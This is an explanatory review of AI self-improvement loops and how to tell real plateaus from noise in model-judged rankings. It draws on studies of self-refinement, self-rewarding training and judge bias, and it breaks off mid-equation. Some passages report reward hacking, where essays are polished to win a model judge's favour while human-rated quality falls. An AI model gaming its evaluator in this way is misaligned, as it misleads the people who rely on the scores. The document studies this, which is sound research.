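# Diminishing returns in AI self-improvement, and how to tell a real plateau from noise in model-judged rankings

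## What are a round, a plateau and a model judge?

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly produces something, assesses it, and uses the assessment to produce something better. One pass through the loop is a round. Each round yields a version, such as a revised answer, a retrained model or a rewritten program, and the next round starts from that version. A chain is one complete run of the loop, from its starting point through its last round.

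Researchers want to know how long such loops keep producing improvements. They can easily measure a sorting program by running and timing it. Essays, advice and conversation have no answer key, so researchers commonly have another language model, called a model judge, grade them. The curve they plot from those grades depends on both how the loop changed the answers and how the judge behaved.

### Three loops

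The simplest loop revises an answer. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and then uses that feedback to rewrite it. In one example, the model writes code to sum the numbers from 1 to N. The first draft adds the numbers one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the code could use the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revision does. The prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback, and the loop ends after a set number of passes (at most four in these experiments) or when the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough. The model itself does not change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes this as improvement through extra computation, which typically doesn't last, so a model given the same question later would start again from a first draft.

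A second loop retrains the model on its own outputs, which it also judges. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 2 70B and first trained it on human-written examples. The resulting model wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and scored every answer out of five. If the four answers to a request for travel advice score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and a training method called direct preference optimisation shifts the model towards the higher-scoring answer and away from the lower-scoring one. The retrained model then writes and scores the answers for the next round, so the judge also changes from round to round.

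The third loop occurs in agents. An agent is a model together with its scaffold, which is the code, tools, prompts and memory around the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop. It gives the example of a coding agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it. In later rounds, the agent can check repairs it couldn't check before, even though the model hasn't changed.

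An agent can also rewrite its own code. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², which proposes a change to a research agent's code, runs the changed agent on a set of research tasks, and grades the results on data that the agent never sees. The system keeps the change only if the grade beats the best so far. Over eight days it made 99 proposals and kept seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The best recorded grade cannot fall under this rule, even if the agent's real ability does.

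### Diminishing returns, plateau, decline

Returns diminish when each round still adds quality, but less than the round before. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts. The average score rose from 29.0 for the first draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three revisions. The gains shrank from 11.3 to 6.4 to 3.0 points, but the score was still rising at the third revision.

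A plateau is a stretch of rounds in which true quality changes by less than a margin fixed in advance. Whether a stretch qualifies depends on the margin chosen. For example, the last step of the concept task falls within a five-point margin but not a one-point margin. The margin applies to the total change over the stretch, because ten rounds that each add nine-tenths of the margin would together add nine times the margin. A decline is a stretch in which true quality falls.

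Some levelling-off follows from arithmetic. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the first version scores 0.6, and every round adds something. The gains cannot sum to more than 0.4, however many rounds follow, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state this as a theorem: if η_t is the gain in round t and V(z_0) is the quality at the start, the sum of all η_t is at most 1 − V(z_0). Shrinking gains on a bounded score are therefore to be expected. The theorem doesn't determine when the gains shrink, though (gains of 0.01 could continue for forty rounds), and it assumes that quality has a fixed maximum, which the researchers acknowledge an open-ended goal might not have. A study can usefully find out when a loop levels off and at what quality.

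All of these definitions concern true quality, but studies of open-ended work record judged quality. For an essay, a workable stand-in for true quality is the average opinion of many competent readers who do not know which round they are reading. Even human standards can shift, though. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes calling both answers bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People's standard for "good enough" shifted without changing their view of which model was better, which is a good reason to have readers compare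 two versions side by side.

### How a model judge is used

In the simplest format, the judge receives one answer and returns a number. In one prompt from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then give a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 two-part questions, uses a scale of 1 to 10.

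Single scores take only one call per answer, but they tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran ten models on MT-Bench, and the main judge's scores averaged 9.58 out of 10, which leaves little room for a later version to show an improvement. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on forming hypotheses, 95% to 98% of the scores in scientific fields were 4 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5, while head-to-head comparisons clearly separated the same systems.

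*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that between 4.1% and 4.5% of the variation in such scores comes from the system that wrote the answer, on questions from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, another common benchmark. Much of the rest cancels out when every system answers the same questions, but a single judge's own bias toward one system remains however many questions the test contains.

The alternative is a pairwise verdict, in which the judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. A version's win rate is the share of verdicts it wins against a named opponent. Judges may favour whichever answer comes first, which is one kind of judge bias (a consistent error that repetition does not remove). Careful researchers therefore ask for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers. Yuan and colleagues did this and counted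 two contradictory verdicts as a tie.

Someone studying a loop must then choose the opponent. Comparing each version with the previous one directly tests whether the latest pass helped. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline puts their scores on the same scale. AlpacaEval 2 compares answers to 805 prompts with those of one GPT-4 Turbo model, and Arena-Hard uses 500 prompts and an older GPT-4. The choice of opponent can affect the shape of the curve, as the three successive models of Yuan and colleagues illustrate. GPT-4 was the judge in every row.

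| Format | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts against the previous model | – | 55.5% won, 11.7% lost | 47.7% won, 12.5% lost |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average score out of 10 (MT-Bench) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |

In the first row, the surplus of wins over losses shrinks from 43.8 points to 35.2, which looks like diminishing returns. In the second row, the gains are nearly equal, at 5.4 and 5.1 points. In the third, they are 0.23 and 0.24, so there is no slowing. Both the prompts and the formats differ between rows, so we can't tell from the table which of them causes the different patterns.

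In a round-robin, every version is compared with every other. Six versions make 15 pairings, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of versions. The extra comparisons help guard against inconsistent rankings, because model judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that these cycles make a ranking by win rate against one baseline depend on which model is the baseline. When they ran a round-robin among 20 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose slightly, from 95.0% to 96.4%. Partial tournaments need fewer comparisons. In *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a loop in which one model both writes and judges candidate solutions, each candidate is compared with only four randomly chosen others per generation.

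A rank reversal is when two versions change order because the judge, the baseline, the run or the set of prompts has changed. Even trivial changes can cause one. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a cosmetic change to the ordering in the scoring prompt changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### From win rates to strengths

A round-robin produces a grid of win rates, and a ranking needs one number per version. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version a strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

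P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two entries of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. An entry that is stronger by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that is stronger by 2 has an 88% chance. Only differences in strength affect these chances, so the zero point is arbitrary. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable.

For a single pairing, the formula can be rearranged to give the difference in strength, a − b = ln(P/(1 − P)). The second model in the table won 55.5% of its comparisons with the first, lost 11.7% and tied 32.8%. If a tie counts as half a win, a common convention, its win rate is 55.5 + 16.4 = 71.9%, and the difference in strength is ln(0.719/0.281), or about 0.94.

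Elo ratings express the same relation in other units. The chance that A beats B is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings. One unit of Bradley–Terry strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, so the difference of 0.94 comes to 163 points. Chess federations update ratings after every game because players improve and fade. LMSYS, which ran the Chatbot Arena website, replaced such running updates with a Bradley–Terry fit because most models are static, so the order of the games should not matter (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). The same reasoning applies to the saved versions of a chain, which don't change after they are written.

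The model also requires that differences add up, which may not hold in real data. By the same conversion, the third model in the table is 0.74 above the second and therefore 1.68 above the first, so it should have a win rate of 84% against the first. Yuan and colleagues also compared the third model with a baseline that GPT-4 had judged almost level with the first. The third model won 62.5% of these comparisons and lost 9.8%, a win rate of 76%. With only 256 prompts, chance may account for part of the gap, but a curve built by adding up the differences between neighbouring models can overstate the total improvement.

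### An essay in five rounds

Suppose that a model revises each of a hundred student essays five times. Each essay then has a chain of six versions, from version 0 (the student's own) to version 5. A judge compares each version with the one before. Version 1 beats version 0 in 75% of the chains, and version 2 beats version 1 in 62%. In the last three rounds, the newer version wins in 51%, 50% and 51% of the chains. These figures are invented, but the set-up follows *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised college application essays for five rounds, with the same model as author and judge.

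The flat stretch after version 2 has four possible explanations. The first is a true plateau, in which the model has made all the improvements it can and later revisions only change the wording.

The gain may also be too small to detect. If each late revision wins 52% of the time, 100 verdicts are too few to detect it, because the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points. Narrowing that to two points takes about 2,400 verdicts. These small gains still add up, so under the Bradley–Terry model version 5 would beat version 2 in 56% of comparisons. The judge's inconsistency adds to the uncertainty. The flip rate measures this inconsistency as the share of repeated verdicts on an identical comparison that differ from the judge's majority verdict.

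The judge may also fail to detect a real improvement. A revision might replace a wrong date with the right one, and a judge without the information to check the date would rate the two versions the same. Or the earlier version may already have the highest possible score. In either case, collecting ten times as many verdicts would estimate the 50% win rate more precisely but still not reveal the improvement.

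The last possibility is that bias hides a loss. The essays get longer and more polished while their ideas get weaker, and the judge's bias toward polish offsets the loss. Pan and colleagues observed something close to this. Three human graders marked each essay on the same 1-to-10 rubric that the judge used, and no grader saw two versions from one chain. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

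## Does an answer keep getting better when a model revises it again and again?

Revision is the easiest self-improvement loop to study, because researchers only have to prompt the model again. They have tried it on school maths, bar-exam essays, privacy policies and film reviews. When nobody tells the model what is wrong, its answers often improve slightly in the first round or two and then level off. On some tasks they get worse from the first revision. Answers can keep improving for several rounds if the model gets outside feedback.

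### The 2023 dispute

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks, and the gains varied widely. When GPT-4 revised its replies in a dialogue, GPT-4 as judge preferred the revised reply to the first draft by 74.6% to 25.4%. On school maths problems, which have an answer key, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Models rarely noticed their mistakes in maths. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its answers on 94% of the problems, although about 25% of its answers were wrong, so it flagged at most a quarter of the errors.

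The pattern of gains also differed by task. The share of programs that the models sped up rose from 22.0% to 27.0% after the first revision, then to 27.9% and 28.8% after the next two, so the first revision brought most of the gain. On the task of reversing a review's sentiment, the score rose by 1.0, 1.2 and 0.7 points, with no clear slowdown before the third revision.

Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that revision made reasoning worse. GPT-4 reviewed and redid its answers to 200 school maths problems, which were scored with an answer key. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had stopped revising as soon as the answer matched the key. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% under that rule, but it could not have fallen, because the rule keeps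 every right answer and allows another try only at the wrong ones.

Revision also takes extra calls to the model, which might improve accuracy more if used differently. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, and accuracy reached 83.0%. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues also retested the concept task from the previous section, where Self-Refine had shown some of its largest gains. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When they wrote a fuller first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1. So at least part of the early rise in that curve came from an incomplete first prompt. If the first revision merely supplies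 the missing instructions, one would expect the score to rise steeply in the first round and then flatten.

### Newer models and longer chains

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 marks each answer against the checklist, and the answer passes only if it satisfies every question. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the checklist questions and found 96.1% appropriate, which supports the checklists but doesn't test GPT-4.1's marking.

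In the self-refinement test, the model writes an answer and then gets up to four chances to revise it, with no hint about what is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, passed 29.5% of the problems with its first answers and 30.7%, 31.1%, 31.1% and 31.3% after the four revisions. That is 18 more problems out of 1,000, 12 of them from the first revision. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to a peak of 29.5% and ended at 29.1%. GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4% to 21.9% after the first revision and stayed there.

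The strict pass mark misses some progress, because an answer that improves from satisfying five of ten items to eight still fails. The models could also choose to stop revising, and on average they did so after two or three revisions. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 20.8% in the first revision and then scored exactly 20.8% three more times, perhaps because it had stopped revising most of its answers. The flat part of these curves therefore includes both answers that revision failed to improve and answers that the model no longer revised. The curves also average across fields with different results. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while the leading models' scores in science and maths changed by between −1.2 and +2.5 points.

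The gains may be small partly because newer models do much of their revising before they give a first answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long train of thought in which they try approaches, check them and start again. Lee and colleagues found that R1's reasoning shrank by 69.7% after the first answer. In later rounds, R1 mostly confirmed that its existing answer was sound.

*GIER* (Dewri, 2025) tracked several measures of quality over five revisions. GPT-4.1 received descriptions of typical flaws, scored its own answer against each one, explained the scores and revised. One task was to find the evidence in an abstract for or against a scientific claim. Another was to pick out the sentences in a privacy policy that answer a user's question. Dewri scored the answers on both tasks against human annotations, with 100 items per task.

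| Measure | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science: share of the evidence found | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Privacy: share of the right sentences found (recall) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Privacy: share of chosen sentences that were right (precision) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. In the privacy task, though, precision fell while recall rose, which would happen if the model simply chose more sentences each round. Their harmonic mean, a common combined score, rose only from 0.54 to 0.59 over the five rounds. The model also claimed to find an answer to 33 of the 50 questions that the policies didn't address, up from 21. Whether these answers improved depends on how much a reader minds irrelevant sentences, so two judges with different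 priorities could rank the same series of revisions in opposite orders.

As in the concept task, much of the improvement came from a better first prompt. Adding the descriptions of flaws to it raised the share of scientific evidence found from 0.63 to 0.74, as much as all five later revisions combined. Dewri also cites the rising p-values of the later rounds as a sign of levelling off, but a later section explains why a rising p-value does not show a plateau.

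Gains from revision don't always shrink with each round. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models a worked example of a similar problem and had them draft a line of reasoning. The models then revised it for up to three rounds, each time suggesting changes, reviewing them and applying the best. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with an answer key, a 14-billion-parameter model went from 54.0% to 59.3%, 59.3% and 60.0%, which looks like a plateau after one round. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that also has a key, the same model went from 59.6% to 60.4%, 61.2% and 63.0%, with its largest gain in the last round. The scores are averages of five runs, and AIME has only 30 problems, so the step from 59.3% to 60.0% is one more right answer in 150.

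The results were less favourable on that study's open-ended questions, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on general questions fell from 51.7% to 48.9% in the first round and ended at 48.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the scoring was too noisy to reward or guide the revisions, but harmful revisions would also lower the scores. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025) reports that quality levelled off after about three rounds. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the comparison covered only those that had already improved by the loop's own scoring.

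### Can a model learn from its own draft?

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) compared how people and models revise answers. Each participant, human or model, did a task twice. The first time, they saw only the task. The second time, they also saw an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's, but received no other information. They said whether they agreed with it and then gave a new answer.

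The first of the three tasks was to guess reviewers' ratings out of ten from the text of 908 film reviews, scored by mean squared error, so lower is better. The second was to pick which of four rationales led to a given answer to a maths question, where the answer might be wrong (709 items with an answer key). The third was to answer questions about the order of events in a passage, and a model judge marked the 250 free-text answers. About five crowdworkers did each item. Each cell of the table gives the first-pass result and then the second.

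| | Film ratings (error) | Maths rationales (accuracy) | Order of events (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
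| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

Only people improved on all three tasks. On film ratings, revision raised every model's error by 5% to 29% but cut people's average error by 18%. People started with a larger error than any model on that task, so they had more room to improve. That can't fully explain the difference, because on the maths task people started level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gained five points, while it lost one.

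To separate the effect of seeing the draft from the luck of a second attempt, Tao and colleagues ran each model ten times in two ways, having it either revise its draft or answer again without seeing the draft. Revising gave worse film ratings than answering again for all five models. On the maths task, revising made no significant difference for four models and made Claude's results worse. Claude did improve significantly on the order of events, scoring 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when answering again (p = 0.002), although the paper says revision never gave a significant improvement. Since a model judge marked that task, the gain may lie partly in how Claude worded its answers.

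They also continued the maths task for up to five passes with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A model revised its answer with no other draft in view, with a second draft of its own, or with the other model's draft. Nearly all of the change came in the first revision, and later ones added almost nothing. The only notable gain came when the weaker model saw the stronger one's answer, and it was also limited to the first revision. This is a plateau of a kind, although the self-revision chains had hardly improved before reaching it.

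The researchers explain their results with an argument from information theory. A model writes its draft from the question and the information it already has, so the draft contains no new evidence about the right answer, and rereading it cannot reduce the model's uncertainty. They estimate the chance p of a right answer from ten runs and define the gain from a revision as log₂(p after/p before), in bits. If 5 runs in 10 were right before and 8 in 10 afterwards, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. They acknowledge that this measure restates the change in accuracy on another scale and isn't separate evidence for the argument.

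The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can have all the information it needs and still get an answer wrong for lack of computation. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. The question already determines the answer, which is 89 × 97. If a model answers 87 × 99 in its first draft, it can multiply the two numbers, get 8,613 and learn without outside help that the draft is wrong.

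Experiments also show that answers can improve without outside information. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, majority voting over nine answers from GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. When Wang and colleagues ran plain Self-Refine on AIME and GPQA with three models, it beat a single direct answer in five of the six cases, by up to 6.7 points. The people in the 2026 study also improved when they were given only the question and an earlier answer.

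The finding that these models gained little when prompted in this way still holds. They had some ability to detect errors, since on the maths task they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. But accuracy can stay flat even so. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 80 right, then changes 2% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It loses 1.6 right answers. It also changes four wrong ones, and if it picks among the remaining three options at random, it fixes 1.3 of them on average. The model ends up slightly worse, even though it is ten times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

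Tao and colleagues tested the correction step by telling each model whether its answer was right or wrong. Random guessing among the other three options would fix 33.3% of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 37.2%, but GPT-4o fixed 33.4%, about the same as chance, and Mistral and Llama fixed only about 17%. When told an answer was right, the models kept it at least 97% of the time, which accounts for much of the improvement in accuracy, particularly for the weaker models.

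The wording of the prompt also affects how often models revise. Asking a model whether it agrees encourages it to disagree. When the researchers told models to change a film rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models revised far less often and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some.

The five main models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers repeated the maths task with two newer models, running each five times. After one revision, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.78% to 96.36% and GPT-5.2's from 84.21% to 83.14%, or by about three and eight questions out of 709. Neither model improved, though GPT-5-mini had little room to. These results cover only one revision on one multiple-choice task, not essays or longer chains of revisions.

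### When extra rounds help

Revision is most likely to help when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A model can check a number's factors by multiplying them, which is easier than finding them. It can also compare its sentence with a list of concepts to see which ones it missed, and coding agents can run tests on their patches. But the only way to check a rating based on a film review is to read the review and rate it again.

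Outside feedback can point out errors that a model can't find itself. Lee and colleagues ran a second version of their test in which, after each answer, the model learned which checklist items it had failed. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 81.7%, then to 94.3%, 97.2% and 98.4%. These gains also shrank, in this case because the score was nearing 100%. The results overstate how well the method would work in ordinary use, because the feedback comes from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 uses for marking, and a user's comments would rarely match the marking scheme so well.

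Further tests with the checklist suggest that models can usually fix a flaw once it is pointed out but often fail to find it themselves. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the whole checklist but not its own marks, it reached 75.8% after four revisions, against 31.3% without the list. When models received feedback on only half of the items, they fixed most of what it covered and little of the rest. This also helps explain why being told only that an answer was wrong did so little for the weaker models in the 2026 study.

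A loop can also preserve improvements by keeping a revision only when it is better than the previous version. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared chains with and without this selection step. Without it, every revision replaced the previous answer, and later answers were often worse. Answer 5 beat answer 2 in only 33% of comparisons, and answer 9 beat answer 6 in 40%. In one example, a request for a one-sentence description of summer, the answer grew wordier with each revision.

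With selection, the model that wrote the revisions also compared each new answer with the old one, and the chain ended when the model did not pick the new one (or after ten rounds). Answer 5 now beat answer 2 in 81% of comparisons. Part of this improvement arises because most prompts got only one or two accepted revisions, so the chains that reached answer 5 were those in which that model had approved five revisions in a row. The scoring also relied mainly on GPT-4 as judge, and a model that chooses among its own answers may favor its own style, which a later section discusses. On one task with checkable answers, forming acronyms from titles, the full loop was right 81.2% of the time, against 74.8% for a single attempt.

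Cayir and colleagues then had the loop's judge repeat its comparisons ten times, with the order of the answers shuffled. It preferred answer 1 to answer 0 every time. Its agreement with its original choices fell to 80% within four revisions and was close to 50% when it compared the last accepted answer with the first rejected one, so the decision to stop was nearly random. A judge that chooses at random will, on average, accept one more revision before it rejects one, even if the answers have stopped improving. It can also end a chain while the answers are still improving by amounts too small for it to detect.

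## Do models keep improving when trained on answers they judged themselves?

Unlike revision, training on self-judged answers changes the model, so a gain in one round carries over to the next. If learning to write better answers also made the model a better judge, each round could improve the next for a long time. But in most published runs the gains shrank or reversed within a few rounds, though one run was still improving after five.

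### One round of self-training

In Yuan and colleagues' training loop, a model writes four answers to each prompt, grades them, and trains on pairs of its best and worst answers. The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B to write and grade answers, using 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts for each round. The current model graded every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the grades and discarded pairs that tied. They trained the model on 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

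The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model would write answer y at the start of the round, and π(y) the probability that it would write it now. The strength of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between them, multiplied by a constant c:

s(y) = c · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected))))

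At the start of the round, both strengths are zero, so the formula gives a 50% chance. Training then adjusts the model to make the judge's verdicts as probable as possible. This raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, whether or not the judge chose correctly.

The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose almost equally in the two rounds of self-training, from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%, but the second round used 75% more pairs, so each pair may have contributed less. The judge also improved slightly, agreeing with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs at the start, 80.4% after the first round and 81.7% after the second. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and the later models had a larger advantage.

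Other measurements were less favourable. The average answer more than doubled in length, which can sway a judge. Scores fell on several tests with answer keys, for example from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. The training seems to have improved the model's answers to open-ended requests without adding to its knowledge. Yuan and colleagues stopped after these two rounds and expected the improvement to level off eventually.

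### A third round, and a fifth

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a third round on two smaller models. In one version, the model graded its own answers using the same grading prompt as Yuan and colleagues. DICE, the method introduced in the paper, scored each answer by subtracting a length penalty from its strength s(y), which measures how much likelier the previous round of training had made that answer. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for differences in length.

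| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, own grades | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Zephyr-7B, own grades | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |

All four chains finished below their peaks, and Llama-3-8B with its own grades finished below its starting point. With 805 test prompts, chance could easily explain its rise from 20.30% to 21.80%, but is less likely to explain the 4.9-point fall that followed, especially since both DICE chains fell by more than six points in the same round. Chen and colleagues had used the same prompts in every round and suspected that new prompts would have reduced the fall.

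Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, used new problems in each round. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths solutions and answers from GPT-4o. After that, the model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers treated its most common final answer as correct. Over five rounds, its accuracy on MATH, a test with an answer key, rose from 55.0% to 55.9%, 56.6%, 57.0%, 57.4% and 57.8%.

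The gain per round shrank from 0.9 points to 0.4 and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 points is only 20 of the 5,000 test problems, so no single late round is convincing evidence of improvement. The total rise of 2.8 points is stronger evidence, and accuracy also rose over the five rounds on two other maths tests, by 3.0 and 2.2 points.

Jiao and colleagues didn't run the same model with and without new problems, so their results can't show that new problems made the difference. They trained a second model, Mathstral-7B, on the same problems in every round, and its score went from 66.7% to 67.8%, 68.6% and then 68.2%. They reused its problems because the new set that had helped Llama didn't improve Mathstral. The comparison with Chen and colleagues is even less direct, since a majority vote on maths answers is a different kind of judge from a model grading open-ended replies.

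A training run can stall because the judge no longer distinguishes the model's good answers from its bad ones, because the model has nothing left to learn from the training problems, or because it has learnt to get higher scores without giving better answers. Different experiments provide the evidence for each cause.

### When the judge stops adding information

Self-training can work only if a model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation–verification gap. To measure it, they have a model write many answers to each question, keep those that the model itself rates highly, and compare the accuracy of the kept answers with the accuracy of all of them:

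gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all answers

If half of a model's answers are right, and 62.5% of the answers it keeps are right, the gap between the two is 12.5 points. Training on the kept answers should raise the model's accuracy by about that much if the model learns to reproduce them faithfully. If the gap is zero, selecting answers with the judge should not improve accuracy.

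How quickly the gap closes depends on which mistakes the judge misses. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the judge accepts every right answer and 30 of the wrong ones. That leaves 50 right answers out of 80, or 62.5%. If the judge misses 60% of wrong answers at random, the next two rounds raise accuracy to 73.5% and 82.2%, and accuracy keeps rising towards 100%. But if the judge always misses the same kinds of mistake, the retrained model makes only mistakes that the judge can't detect. The gap is zero after one round, and accuracy stays at 62.5%.

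Song and colleagues' results are closer to the second case. They trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without first reasoning about them, the gap closed after one round. In a separate experiment that paired different writers and judges, a given judge added less when the writer was stronger, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. A model that improves faster as a writer than as a judge would therefore close its own gap.

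Some tasks have almost no gap to begin with. On factual questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model tested, because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, most models had no gap, even though solutions are easy to check in principle. The exception in the Qwen-2 family was the 72-billion-parameter model, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points.

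The accuracy curve can also exaggerate the early gains. In the first round, the two smaller Qwen-1.5 models improved by more than their gap. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models learning to put their final answers where the scoring program could read them. This formatting gain can happen only once, so it makes the first round look better and the later slowdown look sharper.

The answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@k rose from round to round for small k but fell for large k. For example, a model that answers a hard question correctly in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. If the judge fails to recognise the rare right answer and training reduces its frequency to 0.2%, that chance falls to 18%. The model's average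 accuracy barely changes, but it has fewer right answers to select and learn from in later rounds.

### An equation for shrinking gains

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this idea into equations. They measured uncertainty, which is low when a model gives its answers a high probability. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average for a single answer. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the average for the best of 16 answers, chosen by the model's own checks and its confidence. The difference between them is the gap, G = U_s − U_v, and it drives both downwards:

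dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

t is the number of training passes, α and β set how fast the solver and verifier improve, and k and b describe how strongly the gap between the two drives learning. The solver learns faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β and the gap narrows.

In the simplest case, k = 1 and b = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)G. The gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so it decays exponentially from its starting value G₀:

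G(t) = G₀ · exp(−(α − β)t)

Putting this back into the first equation and integrating gives the solver's uncertainty:

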